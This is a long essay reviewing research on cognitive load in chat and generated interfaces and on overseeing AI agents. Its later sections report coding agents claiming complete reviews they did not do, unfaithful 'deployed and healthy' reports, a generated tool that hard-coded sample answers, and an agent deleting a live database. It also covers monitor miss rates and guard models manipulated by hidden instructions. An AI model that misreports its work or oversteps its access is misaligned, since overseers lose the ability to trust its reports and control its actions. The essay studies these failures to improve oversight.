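A conversation is also a poor place to compare flights. Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, argues that chat works well for stating a goal and summarising results, but badly for exploring, comparing and looking into details. Reddy expresses the problem as a formula:

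overload = relevant items − items visible on the screen − working-memory capacity

A negative result counts as zero, and Reddy takes the capacity to be about four items. Suppose the traveller has to compare the price, departure time, arrival time and baggage fee of two flights, eight items in all. If the chat shows only one at a time, the overload is 8 − 1 − 4, or 3. If a table shows all eight, it is zero. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. A chatbot that replied with the table would also cause no overload, so the problem seems to lie in what the traveller can see rather than in having typed a request.

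### A chatbot against menus

*User interactions with chatbot interfaces vs. Menu-based interfaces* (Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres, 2022) tested whether people find it easier to converse than to choose from menus. People reported a higher cognitive load with the chatbot, felt less in control of how they did the task, and were less satisfied.

*How SAP/ERP AI Chatbots Can Boost Your Sales and Customer Satisfaction*, a blog post by a company that builds chatbots, describes the experiment. University students used the travel website Hipmunk to look for a flight and hotel for a colleague, with fixed airports and a fixed budget, and to plan their own holiday. They then repeated both tasks with Hipmunk's chatbot and filled in questionnaires about the two interfaces.

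About 75% of the students had never used a chatbot to plan travel, but only 12% to 16% were new to travel websites, so unfamiliarity may have caused part of the extra load. Hutchins and colleagues noted that an interface can feel direct partly because its users have adapted to it. Using the website first may also have affected the ratings, since the students had practised the tasks by the time they reached the chatbot but may have been bored with them. Hipmunk's chatbot came before ChatGPT, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much load a current agent would cause. It does show that typing a request in ordinary language isn't automatically easier than using a menu.

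The students were satisfied with the website when the airports and budget were fixed, but less so when they planned their own holiday. The blog post concludes that a good chatbot might help most with open-ended tasks. That is plausible, because a form is awkward for someone who doesn't yet know where to go, but open-ended requests also leave the most decisions to the agent.

An older case study of e-commerce websites favours natural language. Chai and colleagues (2001) found that people needed 63.2% fewer clicks and 33.3% less time with a natural-language system than with menus. The average time per click rose by about 80%, presumably because people spent more of it typing and reading. Replacing ten clicks with one request is therefore unlikely to save 90% of the effort.

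### Where stating a goal saves effort

Whether a traveller saves time depends on the check and on the cost of mistakes as well as on the request:

time saved = time to book by hand − (time to state the request + time to check + chance of a missed mistake × its cost)

Suppose booking by hand takes 12 minutes and never goes wrong, and stating the request takes one minute. The table uses invented figures to compare three bookings.

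| Booking | Time to check | Average cost of missed mistakes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular trip with free cancellation | 1 minute | 5% × 10 minutes = 0.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| A new trip without refunds, with a quick check | 3 minutes | 5% × 300 minutes = 15 minutes | −7 minutes |
| The same new trip, with a second search as the check | 10 minutes | 1% × 300 minutes = 3 minutes | −2 minutes |

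On the regular trip, the traveller saves most of the work. They know which flight they usually take, so they can recognise a wrong one immediately, and they can cancel it if they only notice after booking. On the new trip, the quick check misses too many expensive mistakes, and the thorough one takes almost as long as booking by hand.

People also make mistakes on websites, so the agent's error rate matters only in comparison with their own. If the traveller were just as likely to book the wrong flight by hand, the new trip with a quick check would save eight minutes instead of losing seven. The traveller could also let the agent search but choose and buy the ticket themselves, which keeps part of the time saving and prevents the agent from making an unwanted purchase.

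Many tasks resemble the regular trip. A user can reject a bad illustration at a glance or close an irrelevant web page, and someone who never learned Photoshop can now get a picture they couldn't have made. In these cases, an intent-based interface removes work without adding much checking. Most developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said that agents had reduced their workload, so the savings may well extend beyond trivial tasks.

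Stating a goal saves less effort when a result can look right for the wrong reason. A developer might ask an agent to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords, then confirm in seconds that a valid password now works. But the agent may have made the page accept any password, and the developer will find out only if they think to try a wrong one.

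## Do generated interfaces reduce mental effort?

A table with filters may serve a traveller comparing flights better than a conversation would. A generative interface can build that table for a single trip and put baggage fees beside the prices, even if no travel company has designed such a page. But the traveller has to wait for the screen and then work out how to use it, so even a screen that fits the task better may not save effort overall.

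### From a request to a working screen

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a screen in several steps. First, a language model turns the request into a specification of the user's goal and the features the screen needs. For the traveller, the specification might list a table of flights, a price filter and a panel with the baggage rules.

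The model then plans how the screen will behave. It maps the views the user can move between, such as from the list to the details of one flight. It also describes each component as a finite state machine, which defines the states a component can be in and what moves it from one to another:

M = (S, E, δ, s₀)

S is the set of states, E is the set of events such as clicks, δ is the rule that gives the next state, and s₀ is the starting state. The baggage panel has two states, closed and open. It starts closed, and δ(closed, click) = open.

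Next, the model writes the code, using ready-made parts such as maps and charts, and the browser displays the page. To revise the page, a model writes scoring criteria for the request, scores several versions out of 100 and develops the best one further. The system stops when a version scores at least 90, or after five rounds, which can take several minutes. A high score doesn't guarantee that people will like the page. When Chen and colleagues had a model judge finished pages, its judgments matched those of human raters 69% of the time.

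*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that does less formal planning. A model with access to web search and image generation writes a complete web page, and small programs repair common faults such as broken code or icons that don't exist. An early version of the model's instructions, about 3,000 words long, called for an interactive application even when someone only asks what time it is.

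### Free code or fixed parts?

A model that writes code freely can build almost anything that runs in a web page. Google's system, for example, made a basketball game that teaches arithmetic to a five-year-old. But Cao, Jiang and Xia (2025), in *Generative and Malleable User Interfaces with Generative and Evolving Task-Driven Data Model*, point out that each time the user asks for a change, the model may write very different code. A traveller who asks for one more column in a table of flights might find that the filters have moved, or that the flights they had marked are gone.

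Alternatively, the model can choose from a fixed catalogue of components that designers have built and tested. The traveller would get a standard flight table filled with the right flights. The table would work the same way every time, but the model couldn't add a chart that the catalogue lacks.

Cao and colleagues built a prototype called Jelly that combines the two approaches. The model generates the structure of the information, and fixed rules turn that structure into a screen.

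### How Jelly works

Suppose someone tells Jelly that they are hosting a dinner party. Jelly first creates a data model, which describes the things involved and how they relate. This might include guests, dishes, ingredients and shops, each with its own attributes. Jelly then labels every attribute, and the labels determine how each one is displayed. For example, a date appears as a calendar, and a long list may appear as a button that opens the list.

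The data model also records dependencies, each with four parts:

dependency = {source, target, mechanism, relationship}

The mechanism defines what happens to the target when the source changes. "Validate" rejects an impossible value, such as a hotel check-out date before the check-in date. "Update" recalculates a value, such as the calories in a dish when the quantity of an ingredient changes.

If the host then types that two guests are vegan, Jelly adds dietary restrictions to the guest list and marks the dishes that break them. It changes the data model instead of rewriting the whole program, so the rest of the screen can stay the same. The host can also edit entries directly, view the shops as a list, table or map, and go back to an earlier version.

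Two reviewers checked the data models that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced for 50 requests. They judged about 94% of the items in the data models necessary and about 91% of the dependencies correct. Some of the other dependencies were only redundant, but some ran in the wrong direction.

Eight people from a university then used Jelly for two tasks of their choice, with 20 minutes for each. All of them agreed that the screen was easy to customise. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Jelly took less effort than a chatbot or ordinary apps.

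People still seem to have had plenty to do. In the 14 tasks with surviving records, they sent 120 follow-up messages, or about one every two and a half minutes. They averaged more than eight per task, where the researchers had asked for at least two. Most of the changes they requested were to the structure of the information, not its content. The first screen therefore often lacked something they wanted, although some people also changed their minds about the task. Two participants found it tedious to describe every requirement when the first structure was inadequate.

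### Do people prefer generated screens to chat?

Chen and colleagues compared generated screens with chatbot answers to 100 requests on ten topics. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote the requests and generated the screens. The study used 428 raters, all regular chatbot users in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

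In a second test, 76 people each supplied five requests of the kind they normally made and judged the answers themselves. This time Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, produced both the screens and the chat answers.

| Chat answers from | Requests | Preferred generated screen | Preferred chat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | Written by a model | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Written by a model | 69% | 30% | 1% |
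| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Raters' own | 50.8% | 41.1% | 8.2% |

The gap is much smaller in the last row, which is probably the best guide to everyday use. The second test changed both the requests and the model, so we can't tell which narrowed the gap. The 84% probably overstates the advantage over a real chatbot, because the researchers removed the documents, graphics and small programs that Claude had added to 26% of its answers.

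Chat compared best with generated screens when people wanted a plain explanation. For requests about advanced AI and machine learning, raters chose the generated screen only half the time, compared with 94% for data analysis. Each topic had only about ten requests, so these figures are rough. Raters also chose generated screens slightly less often for short requests (73%) than for detailed ones (80%). For a simple task, designing a high-school mathematics curriculum, raters preferred the chat answer because it set out the steps clearly.

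Much of the preference was for how the screens looked. Raters preferred the generated screens to GPT-4o's answers by 80% to 13% on appearance, but by only 54% to 41% on how efficiently they thought they could complete the task. They also described the screens as more professional, although many thought both answers were reasonable.

Chen and colleagues give reduced cognitive load as one reason for the preference. Their main evidence is that 78.5% of the raters whose comments mentioned cognitive load or intuitiveness preferred the generated screen. This figure covers only the opinions of raters who happened to raise the subject, and doesn't measure anyone's load. The raters didn't fill in a workload questionnaire or do a second task, and they didn't have to finish the job they had read about.

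A model sorted the comments into ten themes, including load. Preference for generated screens averaged about 81% across the ten, weighted by how often each theme came up. Raters who mentioned load were therefore slightly less favourable than average.

### Google's comparison with human designers

Leviathan and colleagues also compared their generated pages with pages made by people. They hired 18 freelance web developers, who spent about three to five hours on each page and earned $100 to $130 per page. The developers could use AI tools.

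The researchers used 92 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 100 prompts of their own that asked for information. Two raters judged each pair of results. The first percentage in each table cell is the share who preferred Google's generated page, and the second is the share who preferred the alternative. The rest were neutral.

| Alternative | LMArena prompts | Information prompts |
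|---|---|---|
| Page by a hired developer | 35.3% / 50.0% | 30.0% / 55.5% |
| Chatbot answer with headings and tables | 82.8% / 13.9% | 90.5% / 6.5% |
| Top Google search result | 90.0% / 6.7% | 73.5% / 19.0% |
| Plain text | 97.0% / 3.0% | 95.5% / 3.5% |

The generated pages easily beat the chatbot answers but lost to the developers' pages. The paper describes the generated pages as at least comparable to the developers' work in 50% of cases, but that figure counts neutral judgments as well as wins and covers only the LMArena prompts. For the information prompts, it is 44.5%.

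The developers and the model were also both instructed to prioritise interactive features and avoid "walls of text". The comparison therefore shows how well the model carried out that style, but not whether a plainer page would have been easier to use. For example, one information prompt was whether 897 is prime. One sentence can explain that it isn't because it is divisible by three, and an interactive page would only give the user more to look at.

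Raters saw finished pages, so the preference figures don't account for the time a page takes to generate. Google's system often took a minute or two, though people could start using a partly finished page in about half that time. At the average reading speed mentioned earlier, 238 words per minute, someone could read a 350-word chat answer in the 90 seconds a page might take to finish.

Newer models made fewer output errors. On the LMArena prompts, these errors appeared in 60% of the pages from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 29% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none of those from Gemini 2.5 or Gemini 3. Leviathan and colleagues still warn that the code can be faulty. They don't report how often the pages contained false information or how long people took to find what they needed.

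Google has a commercial interest in the results. Google Research's *Generative UI* announced that generated interfaces were available to paying subscribers in the United States through AI Mode in Google Search.

### Studies of time and steps

Neither preference study timed people at a task or measured their load. A few smaller studies come closer to doing so.

In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), six reviewers worked through 100 tasks by exchanging messages with a system. For each task, three used text and three used a generated interface. They needed an average of 3.4 rounds with text and 1.2 with the interface. But the number of rounds doesn't measure mental effort, because a form with six fields takes one round even if it requires as much thought as three short messages. The comparison also included only tasks for which the generated interface had already worked in every trial session, so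 it left out the effort of dealing with a broken one.

*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested DOMSteer, a tool that alters an application's existing interface while a person is using it. In one application, people took about 192 seconds per task with DOMSteer and 260 seconds with a chat assistant. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. An agent that did the whole task alone was faster still, but less accurate than people using DOMSteer. These results may not apply to interfaces that a model builds from scratch.

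Generated tools sometimes add work. Before building the system described in *TaskArtisan*, Chen and Pavel (2026) asked six professionals to make tools for their own jobs with Claude Artifacts, which generates small applications from a description. A business analyst's tool worked on the sample formulas but ignored any new ones, because the model had written the sample answers into the code. A teacher had expected an interface to make her job easier, but she had to describe what she wanted and then type advisers' feedback into her dashboard by hand every time.

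TaskArtisan was meant to fix this by letting people reuse the same tool on new data. Twelve professionals did a set of analysis tasks with it and with Claude Artifacts, and the total time was similar. They took longer to set up their first analysis with TaskArtisan, partly because they had to decide how to divide it into separate tools, but they were faster when they repeated the analysis. Whether such a tool saves time therefore depends on how often someone uses it:

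repeats needed to break even = extra set-up time ÷ time saved per repeat

For example, if a tool takes ten extra minutes to set up and saves two minutes per repeat, the time saved equals the setup time after five repeats. A manager who writes the same report every week would reach that point in five weeks, but a traveller planning a single trip never would.

A graphical display can feel like more work than chat. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), people doing industrial tasks reported a higher workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire with a dashboard than with a chatbot, and the gap varied with task complexity. Completion times didn't differ significantly overall. The experiment didn't test generated interfaces, but it is a reason to measure load instead of inferring it from how a screen looks.

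### What people lose when the screen changes

Someone who books flights on the same website every month knows where the date field is and doesn't have to look for it. If the screen changed every time, they would have to look for it on each visit.

Software companies ran into this problem long before language models. Office 2000 shortened its menus by default and adapted them to each user. *The Interface of Theseus* (Bernstein, 2026) recounts that users complained the menus were unpredictable, and Microsoft later returned to full menus by default.

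In a 2004 laboratory study, Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere compared fixed menus with menus that users could rearrange and menus that rearranged themselves. People were slower with the self-arranging menus than with the fixed ones. Most preferred the menus they could rearrange.

A changing interface can still help if it offers the commands people need. Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, varied an adaptive toolbar's accuracy (how often it offered the command a person needed) and its predictability (how easily people could tell what it would offer). Improving either one made people more satisfied, but accuracy affected their performance more. This is encouraging for generative interfaces, because a model that works from the person's request may choose the right controls much more often than a program that counts clicks.

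But even with accurate choices, people still need time to find things. Suppose the traveller takes one second to find a control on a familiar website and four seconds on a new screen. If the booking takes 20 clicks, the new screen adds a minute of searching. With a 90-second wait as well, it would have to save two and a half minutes elsewhere to be as fast as the website. The traveller might save that much by comparing baggage fees in one table, but not if they always take the same flight.

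The menu experiments moved only a few items, while a generative interface may replace the whole screen, which could make the loss much larger. But people who do a task only once haven't learned where items are, so the experiments are most relevant to work that people repeat, such as a developer's daily check on three agents.

Bernstein accepts that interfaces built on demand break the usual rules about consistency, but argues that they may be useful enough for people to tolerate the inconsistency. He cites the file-sharing program Napster, which was confusing but became popular anyway. An on-demand screen could also combine information that separate applications keep apart, such as a conversation with colleagues, a piece of code and a to-do list. This is a good reason to expect people to use generated interfaces, but Napster's popularity is weak evidence about mental effort, since people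 may tolerate a tiring tool because nothing else does the job.

### Keeping the screen familiar

Designers can limit this mental effort by keeping parts of the screen fixed. Leviathan and colleagues gave their model detailed instructions about colours and fonts, and its pages then followed a common style. This helps people recognise headings and buttons, but a date field can still move from one page to the next.

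*Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (Conklin, Capra and North, 2026) proposes design rules that the model has to follow whenever it builds a screen. One rule would require layouts to use a consistent set of components. Another would reject any control whose appearance doesn't show what it does, such as a button that looks like plain text.

Conklin and colleagues also argue that people would learn such an interface easily, because each control appears only after they ask for something that needs it. This is less convincing when someone has to find a control again a month after it first appeared. Conklin and colleagues did not test their proposal with users, and they acknowledge that generated interfaces are hard to verify.

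The user could also decide when the screen changes. In Jelly, people can change one field without resetting the whole layout, and go back if they dislike the result. *Gradual Generation of User Interfaces as a Design Method for Malleable Software* (2026) proposes building a screen in stages, so that users can return to an earlier stage and customise it from there. Participants in Findlater and McGrenere's experiment preferred menus they could arrange themselves, which suggests that people would welcome this control. But using it also takes effort, as Jelly's 120 follow-up messages show.

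Fixed parts also limit what a generated interface can do. One participant wanted Jelly to draw a line chart of share prices, and another wanted smaller text, but Jelly's rules allowed neither. Such limits may be worth accepting for a task that someone does every day, because they already know how to use the screen, but they could remove the main reason for generating a screen for an unusual task.

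## What can a generated interface hide from an overseer?

People can like a generated screen and use it quickly even if it leaves out the fact an overseer most needs. The argument for worrying about this has four steps:

1. A display reduces load partly by leaving things out.
2. Choosing what to leave out requires a judgment about what matters.
3. If the agent or a similar model makes that judgment, the mistake that spoiled the work can also shape the display.
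4. The screen may therefore look clear exactly where the agent is wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from the reports that coding agents write when they finish a task. Applying it to generated screens is an inference, though a reasonable one if the model builds the screen from the same record as the report.

### What agents leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of what the agents did in about 5,000 real coding sessions. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in 11.

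A report can reasonably leave actions out, because one that described all 59 would be as long as the log. A report that omits more actions is also only a weak warning that the code will need changes. When developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports had omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than when developers kept the code.

More seriously, agents often don't report the limits of their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as checking a payments service before release. They planted defects in the files and asked each agent to report the scope of its review. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file, yet agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs.

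| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

The agents that reported a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete, unlike users who received a false claim of completeness. The tasks were deliberately demanding, with defects spread across many files, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. They do show that a model can fail to disclose that its review is incomplete, so its user may not know to look further.

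### How mistakes reach the report

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% of these claims overstated what the work had achieved, and another 8% credited real evidence to the wrong thing.

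In one case, an agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a real health check, but the check ran on an older version, and the new one hadn't started. A green light on a generated screen would have been just as misleading. Users had noticed all 339 of these errors, so the errors that nobody noticed may be of other kinds.

Users also report such problems in sessions that researchers did not record. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described. The agent misreported its own actions in 10.3% of these failures and the state of its environment in 3.2%. These figures do not measure how often agents make such mistakes, because people seldom write about sessions that went well.

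A generated interface can hide problems from an overseer even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a false report of completion as a mismatch between the report and the execution, not as evidence of intent. An agent that has misread a page may repeat the misreading in its report.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a further sign that errors carry over. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. They measured this drift as

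drift = share of the report that matches the plan − share that matches the log

The correlation between departure and drift was 0.55, but some correlation would appear even if agents had no tendency to repeat their plans. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any part of the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so drift cannot be above zero.

### Would a second model notice?

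A separate model could build the display, but it may share the agent's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues argue that using one language model to guard another creates a circular dependency, because hidden instructions that manipulate the guarded model may also manipulate its guard.

Experiments that use models to check agents' claims have had mixed results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small 2025 model to judge whether an agent's log supported its claims. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67%, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. Yang and colleagues had more success with GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model. When they asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. When they also gave it a guide to common kinds of false claim and had it compare each claim with the record, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

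A second model can therefore avoid repeating the first one's mistakes. It is much better at catching false claims when it has specific instructions and the original record, but it still misses about one in eight. These results come from reports similar to those that informed the guide, so the model may do worse in other kinds of work.

Training could make the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of success, models may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

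### A wrong date on a neat card

Suppose that on Monday 5 October a traveller asks an agent for a flight to Chicago "next weekend", meaning Friday the 16th. The agent selects the 16th, but the website resets the date to the 9th before payment, and the agent doesn't detect the change. It then builds a neat confirmation card from its own record, with a green tick beside "Friday 16 October". The price, airport and arrival time are correct.

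The traveller can read this card carefully and still miss the mistake, because the card shows the date they asked for. A second card could use fixed code to fetch the booking from the airline's system, and it would show the 9th regardless of what the agent had recorded. The table compares the two cards for this mistake and three others.

| What went wrong | Card from the agent's record | Card from the booking system |
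|---|---|---|
| The website changed the date to the 9th | 16 October | 9 October |
| The agent took "next weekend" to mean the 9th | 9 October | 9 October |
| The payment failed without the agent registering it | Booking confirmed | No booking found |
| The fare allows no refunds, and the card has no space for this | Nothing about refunds | Nothing about refunds |

The independent card helps when the agent's record differs from the actual booking, but not when the agent misunderstood the request but recorded its booking correctly. Fixed code also can't show a field that its designer forgot to include.

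A card's overall accuracy doesn't reveal how much protection it gives. Suppose that the agent books the wrong date in 100 of 10,000 bookings, and that the card also misstates the booked date in 100. The number of mistakes that stay hidden is at most

hidden mistakes = agent's mistakes × chance that the card is wrong when the agent is

Two generated cards can both be right 99% of the time and still hide very different numbers of an agent's mistakes. If a card's errors are unrelated to the agent's, it will hide about one of every 100 mistakes the agent makes. If it repeats the agent's error in 75 of those 100 cases, it will hide 75. A company that tests only the cards' average accuracy would not see this difference.

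### But every display leaves something out

Human designers can also make bad choices about what to show. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a new display that did worse than the standard patient monitor. Everyone with the standard monitor recognised a simulated blood loss, but three people with the new display missed it. Eight people never looked at the standard monitor when they had the new display beside it.

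The designers, Jungk and colleagues, then used eye-tracking data and interviews with anaesthetists to redesign the display. They could do this because everyone had used the same screen. If a model builds a screen for one request, nobody has time to test it before someone relies on it. Developers can test the system on thousands of other requests, but they need to include cases in which the agent has made a mistake.

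Designers of a generated interface can reserve a fixed place for facts with serious consequences, such as the date, the price and the refund terms, and have ordinary code fill them in from the booking system. If a fact is missing, the traveller sees an empty field instead of a tidy card that leaves it out. The model can still arrange the maps, suggestions and comparisons around that fixed part.

Code can make other omissions visible. Smyth and colleagues used each agent's recorded actions to count the files it had opened, without asking a model to judge. A screen could use the same method to show "41 of 60 files opened" beside the agent's claim of a complete review. This count can still overstate how much the agent read. In 18% of the runs in which agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

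Raw logs are too long to read, so an overseer needs a quick way to find the few entries that support a claim. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched through the test files. They suggest marking any claimed result that no action in the log verified. A link to the evidence may not be enough by itself, since people in the Microsoft study had such links and became more confident without becoming reliably more accurate.

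### Displaying real constraints

An older approach, ecological interface design, reduces load more by arranging information than by removing it. In *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, Rasmussen and Vicente proposed that an interface should support every level of thinking, from quick perception to careful reasoning, without forcing people to think harder than the task requires. *Designing for Confidence* describes the aim as replacing work that uses limited mental resources with work people can do by perception and action.

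To achieve this, designers study the constraints that a system really obeys and make them visible. A water tank, for example, obeys a simple rule:

change in volume = (inflow − outflow) × time

If 10 litres flow into a tank and 8 flow out each minute, the tank should gain 20 litres in 10 minutes. If it gains only 5, there is a leak or a faulty sensor. With separate dials for inflow, outflow and level, the operator has to calculate the expected level. An ecological display might draw the expected and actual levels side by side, so the operator can see the gap.

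Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design*, reviewed the experiments and found that such displays had substantially improved performance in work governed by physical laws, such as process control. Researchers had mostly ignored work that depends on people's intentions. Some evidence suggests that these displays also reduce load. *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* reports, second-hand, that one such display for a nuclear plant reduced operators' errors, reaction times and load.

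In the experiment closest to overseeing an agent, 16 people directed simulated air traffic with automated advice while some sensors gave false data (Bijsterbosch, 2015, *Ecological interface design*). When the display also showed how its parts related to the goals they served, people detected sensor failures better but took longer to respond to the advice, probably because they were checking it. An article on the same research, *Ecological interface design* (2017), adds that the extra information seemed to encourage people to take over from the automation whether or not anything was wrong.

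*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) recommends ecological design for generative AI, but the benefits it cites come from aviation, medicine and driving. No physical law determines which flight a traveller will like or whether a piece of code is easy to maintain. But agents' work has some hard constraints. For example, a fix cannot be live if the running version doesn't contain it. In the "deployed and healthy" case, a screen that showed the running version's number beside the fix's would have exposed the error.

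Finding such constraints takes time and knowledge of the work, while generated interfaces are most useful for tasks that no designer has studied. A model might be able to find the constraints itself, but an overseer would then need another way to check that it had found the right ones.

### Looking and judging

Overseeing an agent takes two kinds of effort. One is looking, which means finding the relevant facts, bringing them together and remembering them long enough to compare them. The other is judging whether the result is right and its risks are acceptable. A generated display can clearly reduce the effort of looking. How much this helps depends on the share of the overseer's time spent looking, as these invented figures illustrate.

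| Task | Looking | Judging | Total if a display cuts looking to 10 seconds | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a flight booking | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute 10 seconds | 71% |
| Review a difficult code change | 3 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes 10 seconds | 12% |

Some judgments become unnecessary when the facts are shown side by side. If the booking shows the 9th and the traveller's calendar shows a meeting in Chicago on the 17th, the conflict is obvious. If a rule is precise, such as "the flight must leave on 16 October", ordinary code can apply it without a model.

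A display can also remove the 20 minutes of judging by putting a green tick beside the code change, but then a model has made the decision instead of the developer. That may be sensible for a prototype that nobody depends on. For a change to a payment system, the tick would need to come from a check that doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent, and the developer would still have to judge anything the check doesn't cover.

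## Which measures reduce the load without letting more errors through?

A measure has to be judged by three things: the effort it saves, the errors that people or software still catch, and the harmless actions they stop by mistake. All three matter because switching off every permission prompt would remove the overseer's effort, and blocking every action would stop all harm, but neither would be much use. Few studies report all three. Some measures leave people with fewer decisions, while others try to keep them attentive to the decisions that remain.

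### Limiting what an agent can reach

A sandbox is an environment in which an agent can use only certain files and websites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code. The agent can change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved servers. Within these limits, it runs commands without asking and notifies the user only when it tries to go beyond them.

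The operating system applies these limits to every program that a command starts. So a user who hasn't read the script behind "python3 setup.py" still knows that it can't change files outside the project.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, so a developer who used to see 50 prompts would see eight. The figure measures interruptions, not mental effort, and the company doesn't report how many harmful actions sandboxing stopped or how many harmless ones it blocked.

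Fewer prompts might also make the remaining ones easier to take seriously. If 20 of 10,000 prompts concern harmful actions and the sandbox removes 8,400 harmless ones, the share of harmful prompts rises from 0.2% to 1.25%. People usually catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, but reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people more careful. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who had 10 actions to review were no more careful than those who had 18.

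A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent can still ruin the project's own code, and Anthropic warns that an agent with internet access can leak any data it can read. Anthropic says in an engineering article that many of its most surprising security failures have involved this kind of containment, although it has put more effort into containment than into any other approach.

Someone also has to set the limits correctly. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that let the agent change live data during development work. Developers' habits may influence these limits more than they should. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. Wu and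 colleagues therefore suggest that teams agree on permissions.

### Approving plans and undoing mistakes

Approving one plan can replace dozens of decisions about single steps, and it lets the user spot a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. But a plan rarely shows the exact command that will delete a folder, so dangerous actions still need a separate limit.

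Approving a plan requires fewer decisions than approving each step, but its effect on errors and false alarms is unknown. None of the experiments described so far compared the two methods on the same task. Claude Code users reject far more plans than single actions, which is encouraging, but participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment trusted most of the flawed plans they saw.

Another option is to let the agent act and make its actions easy to undo. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 answers, 34% included requests for limits on what agents can do, 35% for a clearer view of what they are doing, and 19% for ways to contain or reverse mistakes, such as saved checkpoints. Wu and colleagues left future studies to test whether such features improve decisions or save effort.

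A rough calculation shows what undoing could achieve. Suppose that 0.2% of actions are harmful and that each takes five hours to repair by hand but five minutes to undo from a checkpoint. If the user notices 90% of the harmful actions in time to undo them, the average loss per action is

0.002 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 300) minutes ≈ 0.07 minutes

The loss is about four seconds when actions can be undone, compared with 36 seconds when nothing can be undone. Most of the remaining loss comes from errors that nobody notices, so the user still has to look at the results. Undoing an action also can't help with a leaked password.

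### An automatic check on each action

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 overreaching ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and compares the check with the imaginary overseer from earlier sections.

| | Imaginary overseer | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 16 | 16.6 |
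| Harmful actions missed | 4 | 3.4 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 499 | 40 |
| Share of stops that were right | 3% | 29% |

On these figures, the check catches about as many harmful actions as a good overseer but raises far fewer false alarms. The 17% is uncertain because it represents only nine missed actions out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they don't include any that nobody noticed. Both rates also come from the company that sells the product.

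Anthropic measured the check's errors but not how much effort it saves users. It could save a lot, because a person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see 57 actions instead of 10,000, and more than a quarter of those 57 would be harmful. Someone who reviewed everything the check allowed would have to find about one harmful action in every 2,900, which is the kind of search that people do badly. In Anthropic's later experiment, for example, testers stopped few of the dangerous commands that the check had missed.

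A person's time is therefore better spent reviewing actions with serious consequences than reviewing everything the check allows. Anthropic similarly says the check does not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure.

### Making people think before they agree

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think for themselves before they can accept a machine's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

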